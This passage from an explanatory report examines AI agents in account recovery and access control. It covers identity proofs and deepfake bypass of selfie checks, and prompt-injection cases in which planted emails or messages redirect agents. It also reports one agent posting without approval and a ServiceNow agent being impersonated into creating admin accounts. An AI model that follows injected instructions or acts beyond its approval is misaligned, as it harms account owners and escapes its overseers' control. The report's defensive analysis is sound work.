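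The comparison is misleading. A program generated the test requests and applied the seven policies to get the right answers, so ordinary code could do the same and score 100%. The conventional systems did badly because the versions in the test couldn't take account of facts like the number of reviews. A coin toss between "allow" and "deny" would have averaged 50%, better than two of them. The study shows that a small model can learn a clear policy quite well, but a company with a clear policy doesn't need a model to apply it. Zisad left prompt injection to future work.

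Jing and colleagues used more varied policies, taken from public examples for two policy engines, programs that apply written access rules. On 1,215 requests, the best of three models matched the engines 99.1% of the time, with one wrongful approval and ten wrongful refusals. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 84.2% and refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests, even though it was built to apply written policies. A company therefore can't assume that a model marketed for this work will do it well. The smallest model scored 69.4% and approved more than half of the forbidden requests.

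Adding a second reviewer didn't solve the problem. When the researchers required both the best model and gpt-oss-safeguard to approve each request, the one wrongful approval disappeared, but 171 more permitted requests failed. That trade-off might be worthwhile for access to a payroll system but would make no sense for shared folders.

The case for using models is stronger where no written policy gives the answer. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) studied phone apps' requests for access to things like a user's location or contacts. They collected 14,682 decisions from 307 people and gave the same requests to six models. The models agreed with the majority of users on 75% to 86% of the requests. Agreement with individual users was lower, at around 70%, even when the model had the user's own description of their preferences.

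When participants saw a model's decision that differed from theirs, along with its reasons, they preferred the model's choice 49% of the time. They were more likely to change their minds if they had granted access (60%) than if they had denied it (27%). Two of the models refused all six requests that the researchers considered clearly unnecessary, while most users refused only four. A persuasive explanation may have won over some participants, so the 49% doesn't prove that the model was right that often.

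Groschupp and colleagues assumed that each app described itself honestly and did not try to deceive the model. They also studied people's preferences about their own data, where the user is the final authority. An employer deciding who may see the payroll has to consider other people's data as well.

### When the requester may be an impostor

All of these studies concern authorization. In Claude Code and Codex, the developer has already logged in, and the reviewer treats the developer's messages as a genuine statement of what the agent may do. An account recovery reviewer would have to doubt the requester's messages, because the reset matches the request whether the owner or an impostor sent it.

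The action itself is no guide either, unlike a command to wipe a database, which looks dangerous whoever runs it. *SudoBench* (2026) tests models on 135 pairs of workplace scenarios in which the prompt stays the same but the requester is entitled to the action in only one. Without information about permissions, ten leading models answered both halves of a pair correctly 5.8% of the time. In the scenarios closest to the confused deputy problem, supplying the requester's permissions raised the rate from 4.9% to 51.8%.

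*Same Action, Different Justification* reports a similar result for delegated authority. Models that saw only the proposed action could almost never tell whether the chain of delegation behind it was valid, and mostly erred by allowing it. Trusted records of who had delegated what, and a check that the action fitted its purpose, together separated valid cases from invalid ones.

Both remedies depend on the system having already identified the requester, as does the sentence that improved the reviewers' results in Yang and colleagues' study. "Only the owner may reset this account" is a clear rule, and every recovery service has it. But the reviewer lacks information about whether the requester is the owner, and more precise wording can't supply it.

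Auto mode's main protection is also hard to reproduce. Anthropic hides untrusted text from its classifier, but in account recovery the untrusted text is the claim the reviewer has to assess. A company could hide the claimant's story and show the reviewer only the account's history and the results of fixed checks. The reviewer would then be much harder to persuade, but it would no longer help owners who can offer little besides their story.

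The handling of refusals would also have to change. Explaining a refusal helps a coding agent find a safer action, but it would help an impostor improve their next attempt, much as the phone company employee helped a caller by saying that their guesses were getting closer. Limits on repeated refusals would need to apply to the account rather than the conversation, since a stranger can always start another chat.

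The human results don't transfer to account recovery any better. The 13.6% figure comes from testers who were reading commands in the middle of other work, whereas a help-desk worker handles a recovery request as a separate task. Help-desk workers can still be unreliable, as the Princeton phone study showed, and a model might well do better. But none of these evaluations tested whether a model can tell owners from impostors.

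Employees' access requests are much closer to the coding case, since the employee has normally logged in and the company can tell the reviewer the person's job and the rules for the system. A model could then judge whether the stated reason fits the job and the rules, which a fixed check does poorly. But the reviewer still depends on the login having identified the right person. The intruders at Co-op were using a real employee's account, so a request from it would have carried that employee's name, job and permissions.

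## Proving who is asking before an account changes hands

Critics of AI agents want a fixed check that establishes who owns an account without relying on judgment. Whether this is possible depends mostly on what the owner set up before losing access.

### Why a conversation proves so little

Evidence of ownership is useful only if owners can produce it more often than impostors can. In terms of odds:

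odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | owner) / P(evidence | impostor)

Suppose 95 of every 100 people asking for recovery are real owners, so the odds that a given requester is the owner are 19 to 1. An agent asks each of them what happened, and 95% of the owners and 90% of the impostors give a convincing answer. A convincing answer therefore raises the odds only to about 20 to 1. If the agent instead asks for a code sent to the registered mailbox, perhaps 80% of owners and one impostor in 1,000 can supply it, so a correct code raises the odds to 15,200 to 1.

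These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two results is realistic. A fluent impostor can say anything an owner would say, and can get a language model to help write it. Personal details are weaker proof of identity than they seem, since the intruders at Co-op answered the security questions correctly. An agent's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how well it stops impostors, because in this example an agent that believed everybody would be right 95% of the time and would let in every impostor.

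### What NIST accepts

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US government services but widely used elsewhere, recognize four ways to recover an account. The owner can enter a code saved earlier, enter a code sent to a registered address, get a code through a trusted contact, or repeat the identity check done when the account was opened.

The requirements depend on how strong the account's normal login can be, which NIST grades by authenticator assurance level (AAL). AAL1 requires one factor, such as a password. AAL2 requires two different factors, and AAL3 also requires a cryptographic key that nobody can copy off its device. A separate scale, the identity assurance level (IAL), grades how thoroughly the service checked the person's real-world identity.

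| Account | What the service must require for recovery |
|---|---|
| AAL1 | One code: saved, sent to a registered address, or obtained through a contact |
| AAL2 | Two codes obtained by different methods; or one code plus a factor that still works, such as the password; or a repeated identity check, if the service did one before |
| AAL3, identity checked at IAL1 or IAL2 | The same as AAL2 |
| AAL3, identity checked at IAL3 | A match with the face, fingerprint or other biometric recorded at a supervised, in-person check |

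The AAL2 rule requires "different methods." A code sent by email and one sent by text don't satisfy it together, because both count as codes sent to a registered address.

NIST also lets a service add its own method, and gives the example of an interaction with one of the service's agents, presumably a human. The service must base this on a risk analysis and document it. But the requirements for each level don't mention such a method, so it's unclear whether a conversation could replace the codes or only accompany them.

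### Codes sent to a registered address

A code sent to a registered address proves that the person asking can read messages there now. NIST requires at least six random digits, so a single guess has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being right. It lets a code last up to 10 minutes if sent by text or phone call, 24 hours if sent by email, and, if sent by post, 21 days within the contiguous United States or 30 days elsewhere.

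These codes usually fail because the wrong person controls the email address or phone number. A thief may have broken into the mailbox, changed the address on the account, or persuaded a phone company to move the number, as the Princeton callers did. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) cites this risk as the reason for turning off email and text recovery for users who choose its strictest setting. The codes also lock out many honest owners. Google's *Recovery Contacts* mentions people who have lost their phone or never updated their number.

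### Saved codes and passkeys

A saved recovery code proves that someone has a copy of a secret the service gave the account owner. NIST requires each code to have at least 64 random bits, or about 18 quintillion possibilities, which makes guessing impractical. The service must store only a scrambled version that a thief can't turn back into the code, and it must replace each code after one use.

A recovery code fails if people keep it in the mailbox or on the phone they later lose, or if they read it to a scammer. It also doesn't help anyone who never saved one. For those who did, it's probably the best proof for an AI agent to rely on, because a program can check it exactly and the agent doesn't have to interpret anything.

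A passkey on a second device is harder to steal by deception. The owner unlocks the device, which proves to the website that it holds the right key. The owner has no code to read out to an attacker, and the passkey works only on the site it was made for. NIST doesn't call this recovery, because an owner who still has a working login can use it to add a new one.

A user whose passkeys were all on a lost phone can no longer log in with them. If a phone maker's cloud service copies passkeys between devices, they are only as secure as the cloud account's recovery process. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* therefore requires at least two login methods, including one that works across devices. Physical security keys cost money, and Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* notes that users with limited dexterity or vision may find them harder to use.

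### Someone who knows the owner

Recovery contacts rely on the judgment of someone who knows the owner. In Apple's system, a locked-out user phones or meets a chosen friend, who supplies a six-digit code. Apple says it doesn't know who a user's contacts are, so no support agent, human or AI, can reveal their names to an impostor.

According to Google's *Add, manage & use recovery contacts*, a locked-out user receives a number and tells it to their recovery contact, who has 15 minutes to pick it from three on their own screen. A contact who taps without checking will be right a third of the time, so most of the security comes from the contact recognizing the user's voice on the phone. An impostor who can imitate that voice might get through, and so might a former partner who is still listed as a contact. NIST says services should remind users every year to review their contacts.

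This method excludes people who have nobody suitable to ask. Apple also requires the contact to have a fairly recent Apple device, and Google doesn't offer it to children or to users of its Advanced Protection Program. Setting it up on Google can take two weeks, because the contact has seven days to accept and can't help for another seven. This delay stops an intruder from appointing an accomplice and getting their help the same day.

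### Documents and faces

An identity document shows a person's legal name, but not that they own an account. It helps if the service originally checked the owner's identity and can compare the two records. NIST allows a repeat identity check only in that case. A passport can't show who opened an account with only a nickname and an email address, and some people don't have a passport.

Google's selfie video checks whether the person recovering an account has the same face as the person in an earlier recording, without relying on a name. *Introducing selfie for sign-in* (Gronberg and Forszt, 2026) explains that the owner records a short video in advance, and Google compares it with a new one if the owner gets locked out. The new video must include movements such as turning the head, to show that it is live.

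An account owner can't add a selfie video after being locked out. Google's *Take, manage & use a selfie video* advises people to replace the stored video if their appearance changes significantly, but someone recovering from an accident may not have done so.

Unlike a code, which is either right or wrong, a face comparison produces a score, and the company chooses how high that score must be. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more account owners. The check runs without human judgment only because someone has already decided how to balance these two errors.

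### How well selfie checks withstand synthetic video

An attacker can try to pass a face check by holding a picture or a screen up to the camera, or by replacing the camera's signal with generated video (an injection attack). In 2022, *Seeing is Living?* found that most commercial services that check whether a face is live were vulnerable to deepfakes, including some with defences against them. Both the fakes and the defences have improved since then.

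In *Red-teaming Google’s new selfie video sign-in proves liveness is not enough*, Khambholia describes a more recent test by Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection. A tester made the head movements Google asked for while ordinary face-swap software showed Google another person's face. Google accepted the false face as the stored selfie in both attempts.

The test used the company's own account and covered only enrollment. Nobody tried to recover an account by imitating a face that Google already had on file, which would be harder and might trigger other defences. Two successes in two attempts are also consistent with a true success rate as low as 22%. The test does show that a face that moves as instructed isn't necessarily real.

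Attackers are trying to bypass identity checks. DuckDuckGoose's *How Deepfakes Bypass Liveness Checks in Real Identity Verification Systems*, an article from another seller of detection tools, cites the security firm Group-IB, which counted 8,065 injection attempts against one financial institution between January and August 2025. These were attempts on loan applications, not successful account recoveries.

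Laboratory certification provides the best evidence on the other side. InsiderPH's *iProov sets benchmark in fight vs AI deepfakes* reports that an independent laboratory tested iProov's face check for 40 days without achieving a successful injection attack. Such testing is still uncommon. ADVANCE.AI, another vendor, says in *The Next Frontier of Identity Fraud* that only four vendors worldwide had completed a similar evaluation at a different laboratory by June 2026.

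A good selfie check can apparently resist skilled attackers for weeks, but we can't infer much from that about checks that haven't been tested this way. Social media accounts are especially exposed because they often display the photos an attacker needs. For now, a selfie is safer as one of two proofs than as the only one. NIST allows a repeated identity check alone to restore access to an AAL2 account, but a companion volume sets further rules for how services carry out those checks.

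### Notice, delay and a way back

Since any proof of identity can fail, services also try to give the real owner time to object. The simplest protection is to notify every old contact address before anything changes. If an owner has an independent 70% chance of noticing each message, they have a 91% chance of noticing at least one of two.

A waiting period makes the notice much more useful. Google's *Learn why your account recovery request is delayed* gives a delay of 6 hours to 30 days, depending on the risk. During that time the owner can deny the request, and Google cancels it if the owner logs in. OpenAI waits 48 hours after someone enters a valid recovery key under Advanced Account Security, even though the key is already strong proof. Bitkey, which makes a bitcoin wallet, calls its version "Delay + Notify".

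Apple's *If you forgot your password and can’t sign in* warns that recovery without a trusted device or phone number can take several days or more. In one user-forum thread, *Apple ID recovery shows 6-day timer and no SMS received*, a reply mentions waits of 3, 6 and 27 days and says Apple's support staff can't shorten them. This frustrates owners, but it also means nobody can persuade staff to skip the wait. A company could restrict an AI agent in the same way.

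A delay would have helped many of the Instagram victims, because the attackers could enter their accounts as soon as they had reset the passwords. It would also have given Meta time to notice thousands of pending requests with unfamiliar addresses. It would have helped less with dormant accounts whose owners rarely read their email.

Some services also make changes reversible. According to Google's *Set up recovery options*, Google may keep sending codes to an owner's previous contact details for seven days after a change. If Google detects a suspicious new login method, it disables the method and warns the owner, then deletes the method after 30 days unless the owner confirms it.

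An owner who changes address because a thief has broken into the old mailbox needs the old address to stop working at once, and a seven-day overlap helps the thief. Google reduces this problem for owners with a trusted passkey or security key by letting them make some changes faster. Reversing a change cannot recover messages that an intruder has already copied, so the delay needs to come before the requester can read anything.

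Step-up verification means asking for stronger proof before a riskier action. For sensitive changes, such as setting up email forwarding, Google may ask for a device or security key registered at least seven days earlier, so an intruder can't add their own key and use it immediately. PPC Land, a site about online advertising, reports that Google Ads has required passkeys for changes to account access since July 15, 2026.

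OpenAI's support staff can't restore accounts that use Advanced Account Security, so someone who loses every login method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. OpenAI recommends this protection to journalists, dissidents and others at high risk, and since June has required it for individuals who use its most capable cybersecurity models.

### A user who has lost both phone and email

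Suppose Ruth has an account that requires a password and a code sent by text message. A thief has stolen her phone, and her registered email address belonged to an internet provider she has left. She still knows her password and has a recovery code printed on paper at home. She opens the support chat from a borrowed laptop and asks the AI agent to add a new email address.

NIST's rule for AAL2 accounts allows recovery with one saved code plus a working password. A cautious service could handle her request like this, with a seven-day wait:

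1. **Reporting the theft.** The agent explains the procedure and opens a case, giving the same reply for any username. Ruth enters her password in a separate form, and a program stops her phone from receiving login codes. NIST asks for only one factor here, because leaving a stolen login method active usually does more harm than cancelling one by mistake. Ruth sees that her phone can no longer approve logins.

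2. **Giving the new address.** The agent passes the address to the program, which keeps it with the case and out of the account record. Ruth receives a confirmation code there and enters it. As the Instagram takeovers showed, this doesn't count as proof of ownership.

3. **Proving ownership.** The agent tells Ruth what the printed code looks like and opens a form for it. The program checks the code and returns "passed" or "failed". The agent never sees the code and can't accept a near match or offer a security question instead.

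4. **Waiting.** The program sends notices to the old mailbox and the old phone number, each with a way to deny the request. Ruth sees the date on which the wait will end. The agent can repeat that date but can't bring it forward.

5. **Changing the account.** After seven days, the program adds the new address, logs out all other devices, and has Ruth register a new phone or passkey. It also gives her a new recovery code to print. For another week, the old addresses can still receive a link to reverse the change, and the service refuses to delete the account or transfer its username.

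The thief who has Ruth's phone may receive the notice in step 4 and deny her request. Apple's procedure has a similar problem. Activity on a signed-in device cancels the request, so Apple tells owners to turn off any such device they can't use. A theft victim may be unable to do that. A denial from a phone reported stolen should therefore pause the case and lead to a request for more proof, rather than end the case.

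Now suppose the person in the chat is an impostor, and Ruth still has her phone and mailbox. An impostor with only a convincing story fails at step 3, even if the agent believes it. An impostor who has stolen both the password and the printed code reaches the waiting period. Ruth then sees the notices, denies the request and changes her password, so the new address is never added to her account.

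The case is hardest when Ruth is genuine but never saved a code. The agent must not add the address, but it can suggest that she look for an old tablet that is still logged in, or ask her phone company for a replacement SIM card with the same number. With her number back, she could report the phone recovered and log in normally, although this relies on the phone company's checks.

If neither works and the service never verified Ruth's identity, she has no proof that a program can check. A fixed procedure can settle most of the situations Ruth could be in, but not this one. The service can either refuse her or let someone with the authority to decide weigh her explanation against the account's history.

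### When the owner's agent can read the codes

A code sent to a mailbox proves only that someone or something can read that mailbox, and increasingly an AI agent working for the owner can read it too. Meta's personal agent, Muse, can connect to a user's email and calendar. Joe Sullivan, Facebook's former security chief, says more generally in The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026) that the access that makes these agents useful can also endanger their users.

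Suppose an attacker asks a service to reset somebody's password. The service emails a link to the registered address, where the owner's agent reads it. If a prompt injection in another message gets the agent to send the attacker the link, the attacker has valid proof of owning the account. The service has made no mistake, and its recovery agent, if it has one, may not have been involved. A notice warning the owner about the reset might not help either, because the owner's agent may file it away or mention it only briefly in a summary of the day's mail.

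Makers of personal agents take precautions. Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta assumed the agent may be under attack when designing the system, and that the agent doesn't see the user's real credentials. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, can log in to websites with saved passwords after the user approves. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that the model never sees the password when the user picks a login from the password manager 1Password. Users must take over to change a password, and OpenAI tells them never to paste security codes into the chat.

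These measures protect stored passwords better than they protect recovery. A reset link arrives as ordinary mail, so an agent with access to the inbox may read it without the user pasting anything. Requiring users to change passwords themselves stops the dot from doing it, but an attacker who obtained a reset link could still use it elsewhere. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI warns that its defences reduce the risk of prompt injection but don't eliminate it.

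Agents can also read more than their users intended. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* describes one such case. It involves a single user, but it matters for account security because many services send verification codes by text message.

An email service could hide codes and reset links from connected agents, but this would remove a feature many people want. Asteroid, which sells AI agents, says catching emailed one-time codes is the most common use of its agents' inboxes. Nylas, which sells email tools to developers, offers a better arrangement in which the agent has its own mailbox and signs up for services with that address. The agent can then receive codes for its own accounts without seeing the codes sent to its user.

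Services can't tell whether a person or a program has read an emailed code, so they have reason to rely less on email. They could ask for a passkey, or for a saved code as well as the emailed one. They could also send security notices as alerts from their app on the owner's phone, where an agent with access only to email wouldn't see them.

### The error rates nobody can compare

These comparisons would be firmer if companies published how often each method lets in an impostor and how often it turns away an owner. The help pages from Google, Apple and OpenAI explain the steps in detail but give neither rate. Such rates can be measured. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*, for example, tested whether a phone's motion during a selfie can expose a fake. One version wrongly rejected 2.37% of genuine recordings and caught every simulated attack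 in which the phone lay still. According to the paper, the method still needs testing against real injection attacks.

A company could test its recovery process by recruiting volunteers to recover their own accounts and paying testers to try to take over the same accounts using only what an attacker could find out. Showing that the false-accept rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 takeover attempts with no successes. Standard tests would let outsiders compare the results, and Biometric Update's *AI deepfakes push biometric industry toward measurable assurance* reports that the UK plans a common framework for evaluating deepfake detectors.

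The company should also report results for combinations of methods, since a second proof adds little if the owner keeps both in one mailbox. It should count every owner who had no usable method as a false reject. Otherwise, printed recovery codes would look almost perfect even if few owners had kept theirs.

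## Limiting what the agent is able to do

A proof of identity protects an account only if the agent can't act without it. On Instagram, a request could specify any destination address, and attackers were able to exploit this because one comparison was missing. A company that wants an agent's help without relying on its judgment can instead limit the agent's possible actions until even the model's worst output would be tolerable.

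### Two versions of the same tool

Suppose a support agent needs a tool that emails password reset links. A developer could let the model supply the destination:

```
send_reset(account, email):
    link = create_reset_link(account)
    send_email(to = email, body = link)
```

Or the tool could look up the destination itself:

```
send_reset(account):
    link = create_reset_link(account)
    address = registered_email(account)
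    send_email(to = address, body = link)
```

With the two-argument tool, the company must either hope that the model refuses a stranger's address or add code that checks the address against the record.

With the one-argument tool, the model can choose only an account name, and every call sends a reset link to the mailbox registered for that account. This is true however the model interprets an attacker's lies or injected instructions, so the limit also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Even an attacker in full control of the model could do no more with this tool than a stranger can do with the public reset form.

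Removing the address argument from the recovery tool also removes a possible source of bugs. Code that accepts an address must check it against the one on file, and honest users won't notice if that check is missing because their addresses match anyway. If the tool looks up the address itself, a failure is much easier to notice because honest users stop receiving their recovery links.

The guarantee covers only this tool, however. If the agent can also call `change_email(account, email)`, an attacker can get it to change the address and then send the link to the new one. Developers therefore have to consider what an agent's tools can do in combination. The one-argument tool also relies on the registered address still belonging to the owner, and it needs the same limit on repeated requests as the public form.

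The safer tool is also less useful because it can't help an owner who has lost access to the registered mailbox. A developer could add `open_recovery_case(account, new_email)`, which starts a procedure that a program runs, like the one in Ruth's case. The agent can guide the owner through the procedure but can't complete any of the steps.

### Whose rights the agent uses

Looking up a value works when the correct value is on record. For many privileged actions, such as assigning roles to employees, the model has to choose among values that are all legitimate for somebody, so other limits matter more.

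Suppose Omar, a sales analyst, asks his company's AI agent to summarize last quarter's orders. The agent could log in to the order system with an administrator account that it uses for everybody's requests. If a customer has hidden an instruction in an order note to fetch the payroll, and the agent follows it, the payroll system will allow the request because it comes from an administrator account. If the agent instead acts with Omar's rights, the payroll system will deny the request, because Omar has no access to payroll. The company can limit the agent further by giving it its own list of permitted actions, so that it can do only what both it and Omar are allowed to do.

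This protection doesn't extend to granting access, because Omar lacks the authority to grant it. If he asks for access to a new database, the agent should only be able to file the request in his name.

### Narrow credentials and exact approvals

The agent's credential can also grant fewer rights than Omar has. OAuth, a widely used authorization standard, lets a service issue a token that permits only certain actions. A token for this task might allow reading the orders table for 15 minutes. An attacker who stole it could only read that table until the token expired.

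Zhou and Zhang describe tokens whose permissions an agent can narrow before passing them to a helper agent, while cryptography prevents anyone from widening them again. They also warn that a restriction can disappear between systems. In their example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the company's policy records this correctly. But the credential only grants permission to send mail, so the mail service would accept it for any message to any recipient.

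Narrow credentials also aren't enough if the agent chooses a plan that needs more access than the task does. An agent might produce a report from records it already has, or by sending a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, even though the task doesn't require that plan. Zhou and Zhang conclude that least privilege has to start with the choice of plan.

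A person's approval needs the same precision. If a manager approves "read access to the sales database for Omar until June 12", the program that adds the permission should refuse a request for write access, a later date or a different employee. Otherwise, the agent could do something other than what the manager approved in a chat window. SUDP, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, enforces the match by keeping the credentials with a custodian program instead of the agent. The user approves a description of the operation in a standard format, and the custodian carries out only that operation.

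### Separating reading from writing

A company can limit the harm from indirect prompt injection by giving no tools that change things to the agent that reads emails, attachments and old tickets. Another agent, which never sees the raw text, can then make the changes.

In rough outline, a research system called CaMeL uses two models. One plans the steps using only the user's request, and the other processes untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary code tracks where each value came from and checks it against rules before a tool runs. An injected instruction therefore can't add a step to the plan.

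Planted text may still change a value within a step. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home, where the owner asked the agent to give their daughter door access using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access, but text planted in the message replaced the daughter's ID with the attacker's, and the door system admitted the attacker. A rule about who may supply an ID could have prevented this, but someone would have had to write that rule in advance.

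Restricting the reading agent to very short answers doesn't solve the problem. Zhou and Zhang describe a source that is allowed to answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is approved for release. The answer contains almost no information, yet it determines whether confidential data leaves the company. In account recovery, a reading agent that returned only "owner" or "not owner" would still make the whole identity decision.

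### Caps, logs and a way to stop

When a check fails, a cap limits how often attackers can exploit the failure. Meta's count of affected Instagram accounts averages about 450 a day over 45 days. If a separate program had stopped the tool each day after 50 reset links went to unregistered addresses, attackers could have obtained at most 2,250 links over the same period. The program would have had to compare the addresses with the account records itself, because a cap that relied on the tool's faulty check would also have missed the attacks.

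A cap on actions has to apply to all of a service's agents together. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorizes an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the purchase to two helpers, each with a limit of one, and together they buy two. An agent can also buy twice if the first purchase succeeds but the confirmation never arrives, so it tries again. To prevent this, agents should have to reserve the item in a shared record before buying it, in a single step that two agents can't both complete. A recovery service that runs hundreds of copies of an agent needs a shared count of resets for the same reason.

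Logs help a company find the victims of a wrongful action, though they don't prevent it. A useful entry records the request, the exact tool call, the credential used, the rule that allowed the call and any human approval. A program outside the agent should write the entry, since the agent's own account of its actions may be wrong.

A shut-off switch should cut access at the program that carries out the agent's actions. Telling the model to stop leaves its credentials working, and even cancelling the credentials may not stop requests already sent. Zhou and Zhang point out that if a request has timed out, withdrawing permission prevents another attempt but doesn't reveal whether the first one succeeded. For a similar reason, Meta had to cancel outstanding reset links as well as disable its recovery tool.

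### Excess authority at ServiceNow and Meta

In January 2026, the security company AppOmni disclosed a flaw in ServiceNow, whose software many large companies use for help-desk requests and other internal work. An outsider who knew an employee's email address could start AI agents as that employee, without a password or second factor. By impersonating an administrator, AppOmni's researchers got an agent to create an account with full administrative rights. ServiceNow had fixed its hosted systems in October 2025 and said it knew of no attacks using the flaw.

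Limiting the agent to the requester's rights wouldn't have helped here, because the system had misidentified the requester. The original fault was in authentication, but the agent's authority made it much worse, because the agent could create almost any kind of record, including user accounts. The same impostor could have done far less with an agent that could only open support tickets. ServiceNow fixed the authentication fault and also removed the powerful agent that AppOmni had used.

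In March 2026, The Information reported on an incident inside Meta that involved no attacker. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an AI agent to analyze it. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. The advice was wrong, and after the employee followed it, engineers had unauthorized access to large amounts of company and user data for about two hours. Meta confirmed the incident and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

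The agent had slightly too much authority, because it could publish a post when it should only have been able to save a draft. A person made the change that exposed the data, using their own access. Limits on the agent would have stopped the post, but the company also needed a check on the change, because somebody could have received the same bad advice from a colleague.

### Progent: rules for each tool call

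Several research systems place fixed checks between a model and its tools, and researchers have measured how much some of these checks reduce usefulness. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call against a list of rules about the tool's name and arguments, and blocks any call that matches no rule.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request. In the running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, so the first rules allow only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account. The agent now needs to read mail and post to Slack, so the model proposes new rules.

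Before the new rules take effect, a program called an SMT solver, which can prove whether a logical statement holds in every case, compares them with the old ones. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that rules *P* allow, the new rules *P′* take effect automatically only when

*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*

so that they allow nothing the old ones forbade. Any expansion needs approval. Reading mail and posting to Slack is an expansion. Once the agent has learned the user's Slack name, restricting posts to that name is a narrowing and needs no approval. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. Even if this fools both models, sending email would be an expansion, and an approver can refuse it.

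Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

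However, these tests approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the solver's verdict had no effect. The results mostly measure how well GPT-4o writes rules. Its first rules, without any updates, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had relatively little to do, although a busy employee might be less careful than a researcher.

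Progent assumes that the user is honest and that attacks come from the data the agent reads. In account recovery, the user may be the attacker, and Progent's rules would then allow the reset because the user requested it.

### SEAgent: following where information came from

SEAgent, a system by Ji and colleagues, checks the path that led to an action. It labels each tool by what the tool acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and whether its results are trustworthy and private. As the agent works, SEAgent records in a graph which tools, databases and other agents have passed information to the agent. Rules then prohibit certain paths. One rule blocks any tool of moderate or high sensitivity from writing or executing after unverified outside content has reached the agent.

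Tracing a request back to the agent that started it catches a confused deputy, a trusted agent tricked into misusing its permissions, which a check on single calls could miss. In one demonstration of SEAgent, a web-search agent from an untrusted source asked a smart-lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent was trustworthy and had permission to unlock doors, but SEAgent blocked the action because the request had started with the untrusted agent. This was a single case study, since no large benchmark existed for such attacks.

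Ji and colleagues had more data on prompt injection. On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against one protected by SEAgent. SEAgent also blocked every attack on a second benchmark, InjecAgent. However, the AgentDojo attacks predate SEAgent, so nobody had tailored them to its rules.

SEAgent's effect on usefulness depended on the task. When each task came as a single request, SEAgent did slightly better than the unprotected agent on tasks that needed one tool or at least three, but worse on those that needed two (71% correct, compared with 79%). It raised only two false alarms, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled "unverified", and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. In longer conversations, which require SEAgent's separate memory component, SEAgent lowered overall correctness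 from 73% to 68%, and correctness on two-tool tasks from 74% to 50%.

SEAgent's labels cover tools, agents and databases but not users. The system keeps users' data separate to protect them from one another, but Ji and colleagues didn't test attacks by a malicious user. A company could extend the labels to users and mark every locked-out person as unverified, but the rules would then block sensitive actions for all of them, including the accounts' real owners.

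### AC4A: permissions on the data itself

Progent's rules apply to tools, so a company with five tools that can read a calendar has to write the same restriction five times. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the data instead. An application arranges its data in a tree, such as year, month and day for a calendar, and defines actions such as read, write and create. A user might then grant an agent read access to June 2026.

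When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts the agent's permissions from these, one at a time, and allows the call only if nothing remains. If an agent with permission for June asked about June and July, July would remain, so AC4A would refuse the call. The same permissions apply when an agent uses a website. Before the agent receives a page, AC4A hides the parts that the agent has no permission to see or click.

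Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A with a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. The agent could read calendar entries for June but not July, and could search for flights but not book one until the user granted permission for that flight. It then needed another grant to read the credit card. They didn't measure how many attacks AC4A stops or how many tasks it prevents, so the demonstration shows only that the mechanism works.

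AC4A also can't yet express a rule such as "purchases under $200". Permissions last until somebody removes them, so an agent given write access to a calendar date to move one meeting could later delete another on that date. In the most permissive mode, called "YOLO", a model grants whatever permissions the agent turns out to need. Sharma and Grossman say this offers no security beyond the log it leaves.

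| System | What the code checks | Attack success on AgentDojo | Measured loss of usefulness | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Tool name and arguments | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little or none | An honest user and a careful approver |
| SEAgent | The path information took | 39.1% → 0% | Small on single requests, larger on some conversations | Correct labels and a complete record of events |
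| AC4A | The data and the type of action | Not tested | Not tested | A correct description of what each call does |

The last column draws partly on Zhou and Zhang, who list the conditions under which each system's protection holds. None of the systems can establish who the user is, so they are better suited to employees who are already logged in than to unknown people who are locked out of an account.

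### Official guidance is still in draft

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper NIST published in February, asks how a company can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. It also asks how an agent should prove its authority for a particular action, and how to connect the agent's identity to that of the human who approved the action. NIST has not yet answered these questions. It proposes to build example systems from existing standards, including OAuth, and publish a practical guide.

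The project would start with agents that companies use internally, for office work, security and software development. Agents that serve the public might come later, so the first guide may offer little help to a consumer platform that runs a recovery agent. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a talk scheduled for November 10, Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 responses to the paper and still refers to the project as planned.

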